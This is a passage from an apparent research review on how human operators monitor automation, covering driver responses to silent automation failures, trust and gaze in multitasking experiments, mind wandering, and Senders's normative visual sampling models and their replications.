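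Participants retook control after all 360 failures, but they took longer when they had the game, averaging 2.18 seconds compared with 1.49 without it. Louw and colleagues list the longer time for the drive without the game, evidently by mistake, since they write throughout that the game slowed drivers down. At 70 mph, a car travels about 22 metres in the extra 0.7 seconds.

The centre of the car also left its lane more often with the game, after 35 failures compared with 15 without it, or roughly one failure in five compared with one in twelve. Drivers responded faster on curves than on straight roads (1.52 seconds compared with 2.41), probably because a car that stops steering on a curve soon points the wrong way. Even so, 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on curves, where drivers had less time to correct the car's path.

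These drivers had unusually good reason to expect a failure, because they had been told that the automation would fail without warning and it did so every few minutes. Their responses also got faster with practice, from 2.21 seconds at the first failure to 1.57 seconds at the third. Louw and colleagues expect drivers who don't anticipate a failure to respond more slowly and miss more failures.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of looking away, because the game also occupied a hand and some thought. Louw and colleagues compared the two drives as a whole. A closer test would use only the drive with the game and compare failures that began while the driver was looking at the road with those that began while the driver was looking at the screen.

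Louw and colleagues describe a crash on a real road, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car's software classified the pedestrian as a false detection until the last second, and the safety driver, who was supposed to be monitoring the road, was watching a show on a phone.

### Crashing into an object in plain view

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) used three test-track experiments with 106 drivers to test what happens when drivers do keep their eyes on the road. Two of the experiments, with 76 drivers, combined instructions about the system's limits with reminders to watch the road. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed the videos of these 76 drivers step by step.

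Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that appeared to steer and control its own speed but was driven by a person in the back seat with a second set of controls. For 30 minutes the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h without a mistake. The researchers had told the drivers to supervise the car continuously and to intervene when necessary, for example if there was an object in the lane. Sixty of the 76 drivers had received these instructions as classroom training.

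Then the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane to reveal either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first glimpse the object about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the vehicle ahead hid it again three seconds later. That vehicle swerved when the object was about three seconds away. The Volvo did not brake, steer or give a warning. Pipkorn and colleagues call this a system limitation because the automation was never meant to detect such objects, but for the driver it amounted to a silent failure.

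Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object (28%, 95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%). All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Among those who crashed, none braked, about a third never touched the wheel and nearly half never tried to steer.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes either. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 without it (26%). The groups are small, so the requirement could plausibly have lowered the crash rate by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 25. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that holding the wheel might help in other situations, such as when the automation suddenly steers the wrong way.

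Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. These answers are weaker evidence than the videos, because people who have just hit something may be inclined to blame their expectations. But the videos are consistent with the answers, since drivers who looked straight at an obstacle and left their hands in their laps probably had no trouble seeing it.

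The crashes are strong evidence that drivers can watch the road without being ready to respond. A camera that tracked only gaze direction would have classified nearly all of these drivers as attentive in the seconds before impact. They had the information in front of them but did not act on it, like the 747 pilots who looked at an unsuitable autopilot mode and left it unchanged.

Almost all the drivers were looking ahead at the critical moment, whether or not they crashed, so the study could not show whether looking away does harm. To test that, the researchers would have needed some drivers who were looking away when the object appeared. The setting may also have encouraged drivers to wait. They were on a test track with a researcher in the back, and the obstacle was a bag or a balloon, so some may have assumed that nothing bad could happen.

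### Looking back, understanding and acting

To respond to a silent failure, a driver has to look at the road, understand that the car will not handle the situation, and then steer or brake. Suppose a car will reach an obstacle in three seconds and the driver needs half a second to steer around it. A driver who looks up after one second has 1.5 seconds left to understand the situation, while a driver who was already watching has 2.5 seconds. The driver who was watching will still crash if it takes three seconds to conclude that the car will not handle the situation.

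Pipkorn and colleagues separated these parts by timing when each driver first appeared surprised and when they began to steer. Afterwards, they also asked drivers how much they had trusted the automation to handle the object. The table gives the median times in seconds before the car reached the object.

| Drivers | Appeared surprised | Started steering |
|---|---|---|
| High trust (46) | 7.57 s | 1.10 s |
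| Low trust (26) | 7.34 s | 1.91 s |
| Had to hold the wheel (30) | 7.46 s | 1.31 s |
| Did not have to hold the wheel (30) | 7.62 s | 1.58 s |

Drivers with high and low trust noticed something unusual at about the same time, but those with high trust steered 0.8 seconds later, after the car had travelled about 16 metres further. The delay therefore arose mostly between noticing the object and acting, and an eye tracker cannot detect a delay at that stage. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

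Noticing the object early still seemed to matter. Within the high-trust group, the 25 drivers who avoided the object tended to show surprise earlier than the 21 who hit it. The difference was not statistically significant after Pipkorn and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The measure was also rough, because one person judged the moment of surprise from drivers' facial expressions and movements.

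Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake wait for stronger evidence that it won't. One source of evidence is looming, the growth of an object's image in the eye as the car approaches. For an object of width W at distance D, the image covers an angle of roughly W ÷ D, and at speed v it grows at a rate of Wv ÷ D². If a driver acts when the growth reaches some threshold k, the time left before impact is:

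time left = √(W ÷ (v × k))

A driver who waits for four times as much looming therefore has half as much time left. If looming alone explained the medians in the table, high-trust drivers would have waited for about three times as much looming as low-trust drivers, since (1.91 ÷ 1.10)² is about 3.

Other research supports a role for looming. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019), in which adaptive cruise control failed to brake for the vehicle ahead and gave no warning. Drivers using it braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. Safe-D (2021), a US university transport centre, found that models based on looming matched drivers' responses better than models based on a standard reaction time.

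But looming doesn't fully explain the test-track results. If the inflatable car was three times as wide as the bag, the formula predicts that drivers would steer around it with about 1.7 times as much time left as for the bag. Drivers showed surprise two seconds earlier when the object was a car, but didn't start steering significantly earlier. Perhaps they waited for the vehicle ahead to move aside, or recognised the object without needing to see it grow.

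*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study of drivers' responses to hazards such as pedestrians, also suggests that understanding a hazard is slower than looking at it. People supervising partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving manually, and were closer to a collision when they did. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at the hazard. The researchers found one significant difference in looking, but thought it was probably due to chance because it appeared before the pedestrian had done anything that distinguished that event from a similar one.

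### What earlier gaze predicts

Where drivers look before a failure can still indicate how they will respond. On average, about 70% of the test-track drivers who later crashed were looking ahead just before the object came into view, compared with 86% of those who did not crash. This difference disappeared once the object was visible.

In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) examined the whole 30-minute drive for 54 of the participants. Three patterns were associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking little at the road ahead, keeping the gaze concentrated on the road centre, and taking a long time to look back after an attention reminder. Pipkorn and colleagues report that looking little at the road was the most common pattern, present in 70% of the drivers who crashed.

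Looking too little at the road and staring at its centre both predicted crashes. A driver who stares ahead may be thinking about something else, and a high percentage of gaze on the road centre doesn't distinguish that driver from one who is following the traffic. A warning system that only measured time spent looking at the road would miss drivers who stare ahead without paying attention.

An algorithm that combined all three patterns very accurately identified which drivers crashed. But it was fitted to at most 21 crashes, so it may partly reflect the peculiarities of those drivers, and it would need to do as well with other drivers and other failures before a car could rely on it. The patterns also may not have caused the crashes, because someone convinced that the car can cope may both look away more and wait longer to respond when an obstacle appears.

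Zeeb and colleagues (2015) had participants do a visually demanding task while a simulated car drove itself, then take over in an emergency. They classified drivers as high, medium or low risk based on how the drivers had divided their gaze. High-risk drivers reacted later and more often inappropriately, but took no longer to get their hands and feet ready. The researchers concluded that takeover time depends more on thinking than on movement.

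The direction of the last glance may matter too. Using data on crashes and near-crashes from everyday driving, Safe-D found that the distance of this glance from the road ahead played a critical role in drivers' decisions. A driver looking at the instrument panel may still notice a vehicle growing larger in peripheral vision, but this is harder for a driver looking down at a phone. A measure that counts both glances as "off road" does not capture this difference.

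### Why a takeover request is a different test

After a silent failure, a driver who is looking at a phone may not look up until the next habitual glance at the road. A takeover request removes most of that delay by alerting the driver. It also makes clear who is responsible, which many of the test-track drivers misjudged. An experiment with a takeover request therefore measures how quickly people can return to driving, not whether they would have noticed unprompted that they needed to.

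*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) describes an experiment with the same swerving vehicle and hidden obstacle but a different kind of automation. The automation was fully responsible for driving, and participants could do other things until the car signaled them to take over, either 18 or 9 seconds before it would have reached the obstacle. Nobody crashed. These drivers had been free to ignore the road for half an hour, yet they did better than the drivers who had to supervise the automation, almost all of whom had their eyes on the obstacle.

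The takeover request cannot fully explain the absence of crashes, because the drivers who received it also understood their job differently. A comparison group used only adaptive cruise control and steered for themselves. None of them crashed either, although they received no takeover request. This suggests that drivers could avoid the obstacle when they knew that steering around it was up to them.

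Drivers who are asked to take over may look elsewhere before they look at the road. In another of Pipkorn's experiments, 30 people on public roads each received four requests to take over, which appeared in the instrument panel. After 72% of the requests, drivers looked at the panel first. They all switched the automation off within ten seconds, but some (5%) did so without first looking ahead. After a request, drivers took up to 15 seconds to start watching the road as much as they did in manual driving.

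Drivers looking at something unrelated to driving when the request to take over came were later in every part of the response than drivers already looking at the road. A single initial delay may explain this. If every step is timed from the request, a driver who looks up one second late will also reach the wheel and switch off the automation one second late, even if each movement takes the usual time. Researchers would have to time each step from the end of the previous one to learn whether looking away also slows the later steps.

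The driver's other activity also matters. TRL (2021), a British transport research organisation, reviewed research on automated lane keeping and reported strong evidence that using a handheld device lengthens takeovers. A driver has to put the device down before taking the wheel, which adds time even if the driver looks up at once. Drivers seem to keep some awareness of the traffic during tasks that allow an occasional glance at the road, but not while watching a film.

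The timing of the takeover request can make automation look more harmful than it is. In several earlier simulator studies, the request and the hazard appeared together. Drivers of the automated car had to look up and take hold of the wheel before they could respond, while manual drivers were already holding it. Pipkorn notes that this can produce a delay even if automation has not affected the driver's understanding. In her experiments, the request came before the hazard, so drivers could finish preparing first, and the differences from manual driving were small.

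*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison by testing the same failure with and without a warning, which was a message telling the driver to brake. In a simulator, Level 3 automation began following the vehicle ahead too closely. Each of the 50 participants in the analysis was assigned to all four combinations of warning or no warning and light or heavy traffic. Whether the warning appeared affected participants' trust during the drives more than traffic did, and their overall trust in automated driving fell after the failures. Adding eye tracking would show how much of a warning's benefit comes from bringing drivers' eyes back to the road, because some drivers would already be looking there when it appeared.

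## Is reduced looking caused by trust, competing tasks or fading attention?

An operator may look less at an automated display because they trust the automation, because they have to look at another task, or because their attention fades. Each explanation predicts a different gaze pattern.

| Explanation | When looking should fall | Where the eyes should go |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | As the operator comes to believe that the automation will cope | To whatever else is useful or interesting |
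| Competing tasks | When another task gets harder or more important | To that task |
| Fading attention | As time passes, especially when little happens | Nowhere in particular, or they stay on the display while the mind wanders |

More than one cause can operate at once. In the 1993 MATB experiment, people missed many failures only when they had other tasks to do, but those whose automation varied in reliability had the same tasks and caught most failures.

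### When tracking gets harder

In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) varied the difficulty of a tracking task while keeping the automation for a monitoring task the same. Students tracked a target in the MATB while a warning system with 70% reliability helped them monitor the gauges. When the target needed more frequent correction, the students made fewer fixations on the gauges and reported less trust in the warning system.

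Participants who lost trust in the automation also checked the gauges less often, which contradicts the simple rule that people look less at automation when they trust it more. The harder tracking task more easily explains the drop, because it took up more of their time.

The drop in trust is more puzzling, since the warning system worked as well as before. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, describe Karpinsky's explanation that participants who watched the system less formed a mistaken impression of how it behaved. If so, looking affects trust as well as being affected by it.

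Trust could still reduce looking even though the two fell together. For example, an operator might spend 0.1 percentage points more of their time looking at the gauges for each point of trust they lose. If harder tracking lowered their trust by five points, this would increase looking by 0.5 percentage points. But if harder tracking also directly reduced looking by 2.5 percentage points, looking would fall by two percentage points overall. The correlation between trust and looking can therefore have the opposite sign to the effect of trust on looking.

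Sato and Yamani's team tried to replicate Karpinsky's result with 40 people, and told half of them that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. The team never enforced this. Harder tracking produced no clear change in the time participants spent looking at the gauges. It may not have been hard enough, because participants rated their workload about the same in both tracking conditions.

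The researchers measured performance-based trust, or trust in what the automation does, separately from trust in how it works and in why its designers built it. When tracking was harder, the average performance-based rating fell from 46.3 to 42.8 in the group without the threat and rose from 45.2 to 48.5 in the group with it. The difference between these changes had a Bayes factor of 4.6, meaning the data were 4.6 times as likely if the threat altered the effect of harder tracking on trust as if it did not. Neither group's change was convincing by itself. If the threat did alter trust, it did so without a measurable change in gaze.

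### Telling people which task matters most

A later experiment varied the importance of the tracking task as well as its difficulty. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, analysed data from 34 students who did the tracking, gauge and fuel tasks at the same time. A warning light for the gauges gave 28 correct alerts and 12 false alarms in each 20-minute block.

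The researchers gave each student a target based on their own tracking accuracy in practice. Students in the tracking-priority group had to track more accurately than in practice, while those in the equal-priority group were allowed to track less accurately. The table shows the percentage of time students spent looking at each task.

| Task | Easy tracking | Hard tracking | Equal priority | Tracking priority |
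|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 32% | 46% | 27% | 51% |
| Gauges, with the warning light | 13% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Fuel, fully manual | 45% | 36% | 50% | 31% |

Because the researchers assigned the priorities at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that a competing task can reduce looking. The tracking-priority group also made errors on 11% of the real malfunctions, compared with 3% in the equal-priority group, and took 3.8 seconds to respond instead of 2.4.

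When tracking got harder, students looked at the automated gauges about 15% less and at the fuel display, which was not automated, 20% less. The tracking-priority group looked at the gauges 29% less than the equal-priority group and at the fuel display 38% less. Students therefore took time from both tasks, and did not take proportionally more from the automated one. The warning light may have reduced looking at the gauges from the start, but the experiment had no condition without the light to test this.

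Trust followed a different pattern. On a scale from 5 to 60, harder tracking lowered average performance-based trust from 45.5 to 40.4 in the equal-priority group but left it at 42.8 in the tracking-priority group. Across easy and hard tracking, the two groups' ratings averaged 43.0 and 42.8, although one group looked at the gauges much less than the other.

This counts against the idea that looking less lowers trust by giving people a mistaken impression of the automation. If that were true, the tracking-priority group should have trusted the light less. The averages show no sign of this, though the comparison is rough with 17 people in each group.

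The wording of the questionnaire suggests another explanation, because its items on performance-based trust are about whether the aid helps "me perform well". A student struggling with a difficult target might give a lower rating because they were performing badly, even if their opinion of the warning light had not changed. Sato and colleagues found no clear change in scores on a second questionnaire, which is more directly about whether the system is reliable and dependable. They attribute the discrepancy to the two questionnaires measuring different things.

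### How predictably the eyes move

The share of time spent on each display leaves out the order of looks. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, measured how hard it is to predict where a person will look next. If pᵢ is the probability of looking at area i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that a move from area i goes to area j, the formula is:

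gaze transition entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

If an operator always looks at three displays in the same order, the entropy is zero, and if they are equally likely to look next at either of the other two, it is one bit.

Cui's team reanalysed an experiment in which students tracked a target, monitored the gauges with a 70% reliable aid and answered radio messages. Harder tracking made their gaze more predictable and more concentrated. Students who received 16 radio messages in 20 minutes had less predictable gaze than those who received four. Extra work can therefore make scanning more or less regular, depending on whether it is continuous or comes as interruptions. Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024), who originally reported the experiment in *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, found that the number of interruptions affected response time but not trust.

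In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) found that people with higher performance-based trust moved their eyes less predictably (higher entropy). Trust might free people to scan more widely. But a difficult tracking task can lower both trust and entropy, so the two could also be correlated because both depend on workload.

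### When trust rises over time

Evidence that people look less when they trust more comes mainly from studies that did not vary the competing task. Hergeth and colleagues (2016) had 35 people do a visually demanding task while a simulated car drove itself. People who reported more trust in the automation tended to check it less often, and checking decreased as trust increased over the session.

Everyone had the same kind of side task, so differences in the assigned work are unlikely to explain the result. Differences in how much the task interested drivers might explain it, because an absorbed driver may look up less often however much they trust the car. Trust and checking may also have changed during the session for separate reasons. For example, trust may have changed as drivers became familiar with the car, and checking may have changed as they got bored with watching it.

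Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people who trusted highly reliable automation more monitored it less effectively. This finding supports a link between trust and complacency, but it does not establish that trust reduces looking, because effective monitoring depends on recognising a failure as well as looking at the display.

Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people through three sessions of tracking and gauge monitoring with a warning system that was 70% reliable. Over time, participants' performance-based trust rose and they looked at the gauges less. This happened whether the researchers described the system as automation or as autonomy, a term for technology that acts more independently.

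The trust explanation predicts this pattern, which is the opposite of what Karpinsky's team found when they made tracking harder. The two results are compatible if time and workload affect trust and looking in different ways. However, participants may have learned to read the gauges in fewer looks, or lost interest in them by the third session. Trust could then have risen as looking declined without causing the decline.

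Reliability may also affect monitoring without changing how much trust people report. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), people monitored the MATB worse when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable, but trust appeared to have little effect. Bagheri and Jamieson also found large differences in looking between groups whose trust ratings did not differ significantly. Perhaps people with reliable automation see fewer failures and get out of the habit of looking for them, without changing their opinion of the system.

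### Gaze as a measure of trust

Hergeth's team proposed that researchers might infer drivers' trust from their gaze. This would be useful because a questionnaire interrupts the task and records trust only when the driver answers it, while an eye tracker can record continuously.

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, point out that nobody can observe trust directly. They use a model in which trust is an attitude, separate from the behaviour that may follow from it, and perceived risk is a further influence. A driver who trusts a car may still watch the road closely because a mistake could kill someone, while another who distrusts the car may look away to answer an urgent message.

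People's use of automation can differ considerably from what they report about it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators used a version of the MATB in which they could switch on automation for four tasks. Their reported trust did not predict how much they used it. They were more likely to switch it on themselves for tracking and resource management, and more likely to follow a prompt to use it when their workload was high. The study was small and did not measure gaze, but workload and the type of task could influence gaze in the same way.

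The meaning of a look also depends on what the person is looking at. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust looked more often at areas related to driving, while drivers with high trust spent more time watching videos. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), however, higher trust among 34 participants was associated with earlier, more frequent and longer fixations on displays inside the vehicle, especially a tablet. Someone who trusts a car may find its displays more worth reading, so it would be a mistake to count every extra look at a display as a sign of distrust.

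Trust in one component may also be hard to infer from looks at that component if trust is system-wide, as Foroughi and colleagues suggested.

Walker, Wang and colleagues, in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, tested whether combining gaze with the skin's electrical activity, a sign of physical arousal, could better measure drivers' trust. Such signals can help distinguish a relaxed driver from a nervous one, but Ranes and colleagues consider measures of arousal closer to stress than to trust. A driver may be tense because of heavy traffic and still trust the car.

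### What complacency questionnaires predict

Some people may be more inclined than others to neglect automation. The original questionnaire on this tendency, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale from 1993, is mostly about how much people trust particular machines. One item is about whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items about using and monitoring automation under a heavy workload, and gave both questionnaires to 475 people online. The new items formed two scales, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about monitoring it. The researchers then described situations involving automation and asked people how often they would check it.

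Only the monitoring scale predicted the answers, with a correlation of −0.42, which accounts for about 18% of their variation. People with less favourable attitudes to monitoring expected to monitor less. The scale predicted the answers better than general trust in machines did, which suggests that willingness to monitor is partly separate from trust. But people reported their attitudes and expected behaviour in the same survey, and may have tried to be consistent. The survey did not record gaze, so the correlation does not show how often these people would look at a real display.

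### When the mind wanders

People can stop attending to automation even when they have nothing else to do. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* proposed that complacency might encourage this, because operators who feel that a reliable system doesn't need them may start thinking about something else. On this view, fading attention results partly from trust.

In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested the idea with 16 people who supervised an autopilot steering a simulated drone around obstacles. Each person did two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong way past 5 of the 67 groups of obstacles in one session (7%) and 27 in the other (40%). About every two minutes, participants answered questions on a second screen about what they had just been thinking, how much they trusted the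 system and how hard they were working.

Participants trusted the more reliable autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9 for the less reliable one. But their minds did not wander significantly more often when they supervised it, and their trust ratings did not predict mind wandering. Mind wandering did increase over time. Participants reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 30% of their answers during the first ten minutes and 47% during the last ten.

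This favours fading attention as a cause separate from trust, at least in people new to the task. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of reliability, and professional operators may develop complacency over thousands of hours. Participants also had to click a button each time the autopilot changed course, even when the change was correct, which may have kept them involved in both sessions.

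Mind wandering did not noticeably change how participants moved their eyes. They made about 2.2 saccades a second whether they were concentrating on the task or thinking about something unrelated, and their average fixation length did not differ significantly. Their pupils were slightly smaller when their minds wandered (3.75 versus 3.93 millimetres), and they blinked a little more often. A study that recorded only saccades and fixations could therefore have missed the change in attention.

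It is unclear whether mind-wandering made people miss the autopilot's errors. Participants caught about nine in ten errors in both sessions. Only a few errors came shortly before a question about their thoughts, and participants caught all of them, so there were no misses to compare.

### Long waits and long sessions

Fading attention may have more than one cause. An operator can stop engaging with a task because nothing has happened for a minute, or become less alert after an hour of work. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of 12 people who supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes.

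The screen showed heading, speed, altitude and flap position, which all fluctuated slightly. After waits of 8 to 92 seconds, one of them changed by a larger amount, and participants had to judge whether it had moved in the same direction as the previous large change. The researchers assumed that longer waits would make people disengage and that longer time on the task would reduce their vigilance. They analysed eye movements in the four seconds before each large change, when nothing on the screen required a response.

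After longer waits, participants responded more slowly, made fewer saccades and had fewer but slightly longer fixations. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and their fixations became shorter, but the number of saccades and fixations stayed about the same.

Waiting had a small effect on eye movements. The researchers' estimates imply about 10% fewer saccades before changes that followed the longest wait than before those that followed the shortest. Blinking changed more, rising roughly 60% from the first tenth of the session to the last. Software the researchers trained to predict from eye movements whether a response would be fast or slow was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

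The changes over the session also may not reflect falling vigilance. Participants did not become less accurate as time passed, and if anything they responded slightly faster. The increase in blinking could come from tired eyes after an hour and a half at a screen, even in people who were still paying attention.

The signs of disengagement also differ from those of mind wandering in Gouraud and colleagues' experiment. Their participants blinked more when their minds wandered, whereas Ficarella and colleagues' participants blinked slightly less after long waits. People may disengage in different ways, or the signs may depend on the task. Either way, researchers cannot yet diagnose an individual operator's state from these eye movements.

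### Inferring a cause from gaze

A gaze record can show when an operator began to look less at a display and where they looked instead. This can make one explanation more plausible than another, but different causes can produce the same record. Suppose an operator's gaze on the gauges falls from 14% to 10% over an hour, while gaze on the tracking target rises by the same amount. The operator may trust the automation more and use the spare time to track better. Or tracking may have become harder as they got tired, leaving less time for the gauges.

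To distinguish these causes, a researcher has to change the conditions and see how the operator responds. If the tracking task was competing for the operator's time, making it easier should increase looks at the gauges. A failure that the operator cannot overlook should also increase looking if the cause was trust, but it might do the same by rousing an operator whose attention had faded. A rest break better separates trust from fading attention because it can restore attention without giving the operator new information about the automation.

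## How often should an operator look at an automated display?

To judge whether an operator looks at a display too little, a researcher needs a normative sampling rate, the rate at which an ideal observer with stated goals and costs would look. Knowing why the operator looks less is not enough. Psychologists and engineers have developed ways to calculate this rate since the 1950s. Their methods are based on different goals, such as following a moving pointer or catching it before it crosses a limit, so they can give very different rates for the same gauge.

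### Following a moving pointer

The psychologist John Senders took his rule from communication engineering, where the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem gives the number of separate readings needed to reconstruct a continuous signal. A signal's bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency it contains, measured in cycles per second (hertz). Someone who takes readings at regular intervals can reconstruct the whole signal from about 2W readings a second:

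looks per second = 2W

On a gauge with a bandwidth of 0.2 Hz, the pointer's fastest movement takes five seconds per cycle. An operator therefore needs to look at the gauge 0.4 times a second, or once every 2.5 seconds. An operator who looked every five seconds might see the pointer at the same point in its swing each time and think it was standing still.

Looks per second multiplied by seconds per look gives the share of an operator's time that a gauge takes up. In an example from Eisma's *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (2021), a 0.48 Hz gauge needs 2 × 0.48 looks per second at 0.3 seconds each, or 28.8% of the operator's time. A designer can add up these shares before building a panel, and if the total exceeds 100%, no operator can follow every gauge.

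The rule assumes an observer who wants to know the pointer's position at every moment, never forgets a reading and sees nothing out of the corner of the eye. An observer who can also read the pointer's speed needs to look only W times a second, or once every five seconds for the 0.2 Hz gauge. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, acknowledged that people usually do "check-reading" instead, meaning that they only want to know whether a value is within its limits.

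This makes the rule hard to apply to automation failures. In the MATB, the operator doesn't have to follow the pointers' constant wavering, only to notice when one of them shifts, so basing W on the wavering would require too many looks. If W were based on the failures instead, a gauge that failed twice in ten minutes, or once every 300 seconds, would require a look only every 150 seconds. An operator who looked that often would see only about 7% of failures that last ten seconds, because the rule doesn't account for how long a failure stays visible.

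### Senders's dials

Senders tested the rule on five undergraduates, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The dials' bandwidths ranged from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. In his 1964 results, looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth (W), following 0.05 + 2.44W. At that rate, an operator would look at a 0.2 Hz dial every 1.9 seconds, slightly more often than the rule requires.

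The students only had to notice when a pointer crossed a limit, so the close fit does not show that they were reconstructing the signals. Senders and his co-authors later pointed out that all four pointers swung equally widely and had equivalent limits, so looking had to rise in proportion to bandwidth. A student who looked most at the dials whose pointers crossed their limits most often could have produced much the same line.

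For the 1966 study, five high school students practised for ten hours on six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. Senders's team chose these values to keep the students almost fully occupied. The bandwidths added up to 1.20 Hz, which required 2.4 looks a second, and the team estimated that a person could manage about 2.5. Equipment faults spoiled the recordings of two students, so the averages come from the other three.

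These students looked too often at the slow dials and too rarely at the fast ones. They looked at the slowest dial about 13 times a minute, when the rule called for fewer than four, and at the fastest about 30 times instead of 58. The researchers suggested that the students forgot the slow dials' readings before the next look was due, about 17 seconds later for the slowest dial. Checking these dials again left less time for the fast ones.

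The size of the shortfall depends on how researchers count looks. If a student reads the same dial twice in a row, the film shows a single long look. Senders and colleagues corrected for this and found that students made 1.34 more looks a second for each extra hertz of bandwidth, compared with about 0.64 without the correction. But they estimated the number of hidden repeats by assuming that students divided their looks among the dials in proportion to bandwidth, which was part of what they were testing. Using the students' actual division of looks gives an increase of about 1.0 looks a second per hertz, half of what the rule requires.

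One of the equipment faults showed how a student sampled a display on which nothing happened. The fastest dial stopped receiving its signal while the researchers were filming her. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth, and she divided the freed time fairly evenly among the other five dials. A motionless pointer has a bandwidth of zero, so under the rule she had no need to look at it, but she could not know that it would stay still. If the pointer had started moving again in the tenth minute, she would have seen it only if the movement caught her eye.

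An ideal observer also needs to look less at a dial that partly repeats another. In a further experiment, the researchers gave two of the six dials signals with a correlation of 0.9. Only one of the five students noticed the correlation. As a group, the students spent about 7% less time on the two dials than the researchers expected for unrelated signals. When two instruments show nearly the same thing, people may therefore reduce their looking by much less than an ideal observer could.

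### The Delft replications

Senders filmed his participants' eyes but did not record the pointers' positions at the same time, so he could not tell what prompted each look. In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) repeated the six-dial task at Delft University of Technology with an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second. Their 86 students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar when a pointer crossed its threshold.

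The table compares the looks per minute that the 2W rule requires with the uncorrected averages from 1966 and the straight line that best fits the Delft results.

| Bandwidth | 2W rule | 1966 students | Delft students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 3.6 | 12.9 | 13.2 |
| 0.05 Hz | 6.0 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.12 Hz | 14.4 | 17.0 | 16.6 |
| 0.20 Hz | 24.0 | 21.2 | 19.7 |
| 0.32 Hz | 38.4 | 26.1 | 24.3 |
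| 0.48 Hz | 57.6 | 29.6 | 30.4 |

The two groups' results match closely, although they were collected more than 50 years apart. This is good evidence that the 1966 pattern was not peculiar to the three students. It also counts against Senders's belief that only experienced observers would behave this way, because the Delft students had practised for just 20 seconds with a single dial.

The Delft students responded to what the pointers were doing rather than looking at fixed intervals. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast movement also attracted their gaze. Layout also had an effect: looks per second rose by 1.00 for each hertz when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the screen, but by only 0.44 when the fastest dials were in the corners, the layout that required the most eye movement.

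The students must have noticed fast pointers in peripheral vision to respond to them before looking at them. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) tested this in *Expectancy or Salience?* by showing 33 people only a small circle of the display that moved with their gaze, so they could see just one dial at a time. The slope fell from 0.47 to 0.095, and participants detected 31% of crossings instead of 47%.

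People's tendency to look more at busy dials therefore depended heavily on seeing movement in their peripheral vision. They also learned something about the dials' speeds during each one-minute video, because they spent a growing share of their time on the faster dials even with peripheral vision blocked. Participants watched only 14 minutes of video in total, and the dials changed places between videos, so an operator with years at the same panel may rely much more on what they have learned.

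Given both replications, it is risky to treat how people sample displays as a standard for how they should. An operator whose eyes follow movement will seem to sample fairly well when important events come with movement, but may neglect a gauge that has frozen or one whose pointer fluctuates just as much after a failure as before it.

### Looking where the risk is growing

Senders also considered an observer who uses the last value seen on a display to decide when to look again. He imagined someone reading on a lawn while a baby crawls near a swimming pool. The reader should look up sooner if the baby was last seen close to the edge or heading towards it.

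The same reasoning works for a pointer with a known bandwidth. Suppose it varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ, and the observer last saw it at y. If ρ is the correlation between the pointer's position now and its position t seconds later, then:

- expected position after t seconds = ρ × y
- standard deviation of the prediction = σ × √(1 − ρ²)
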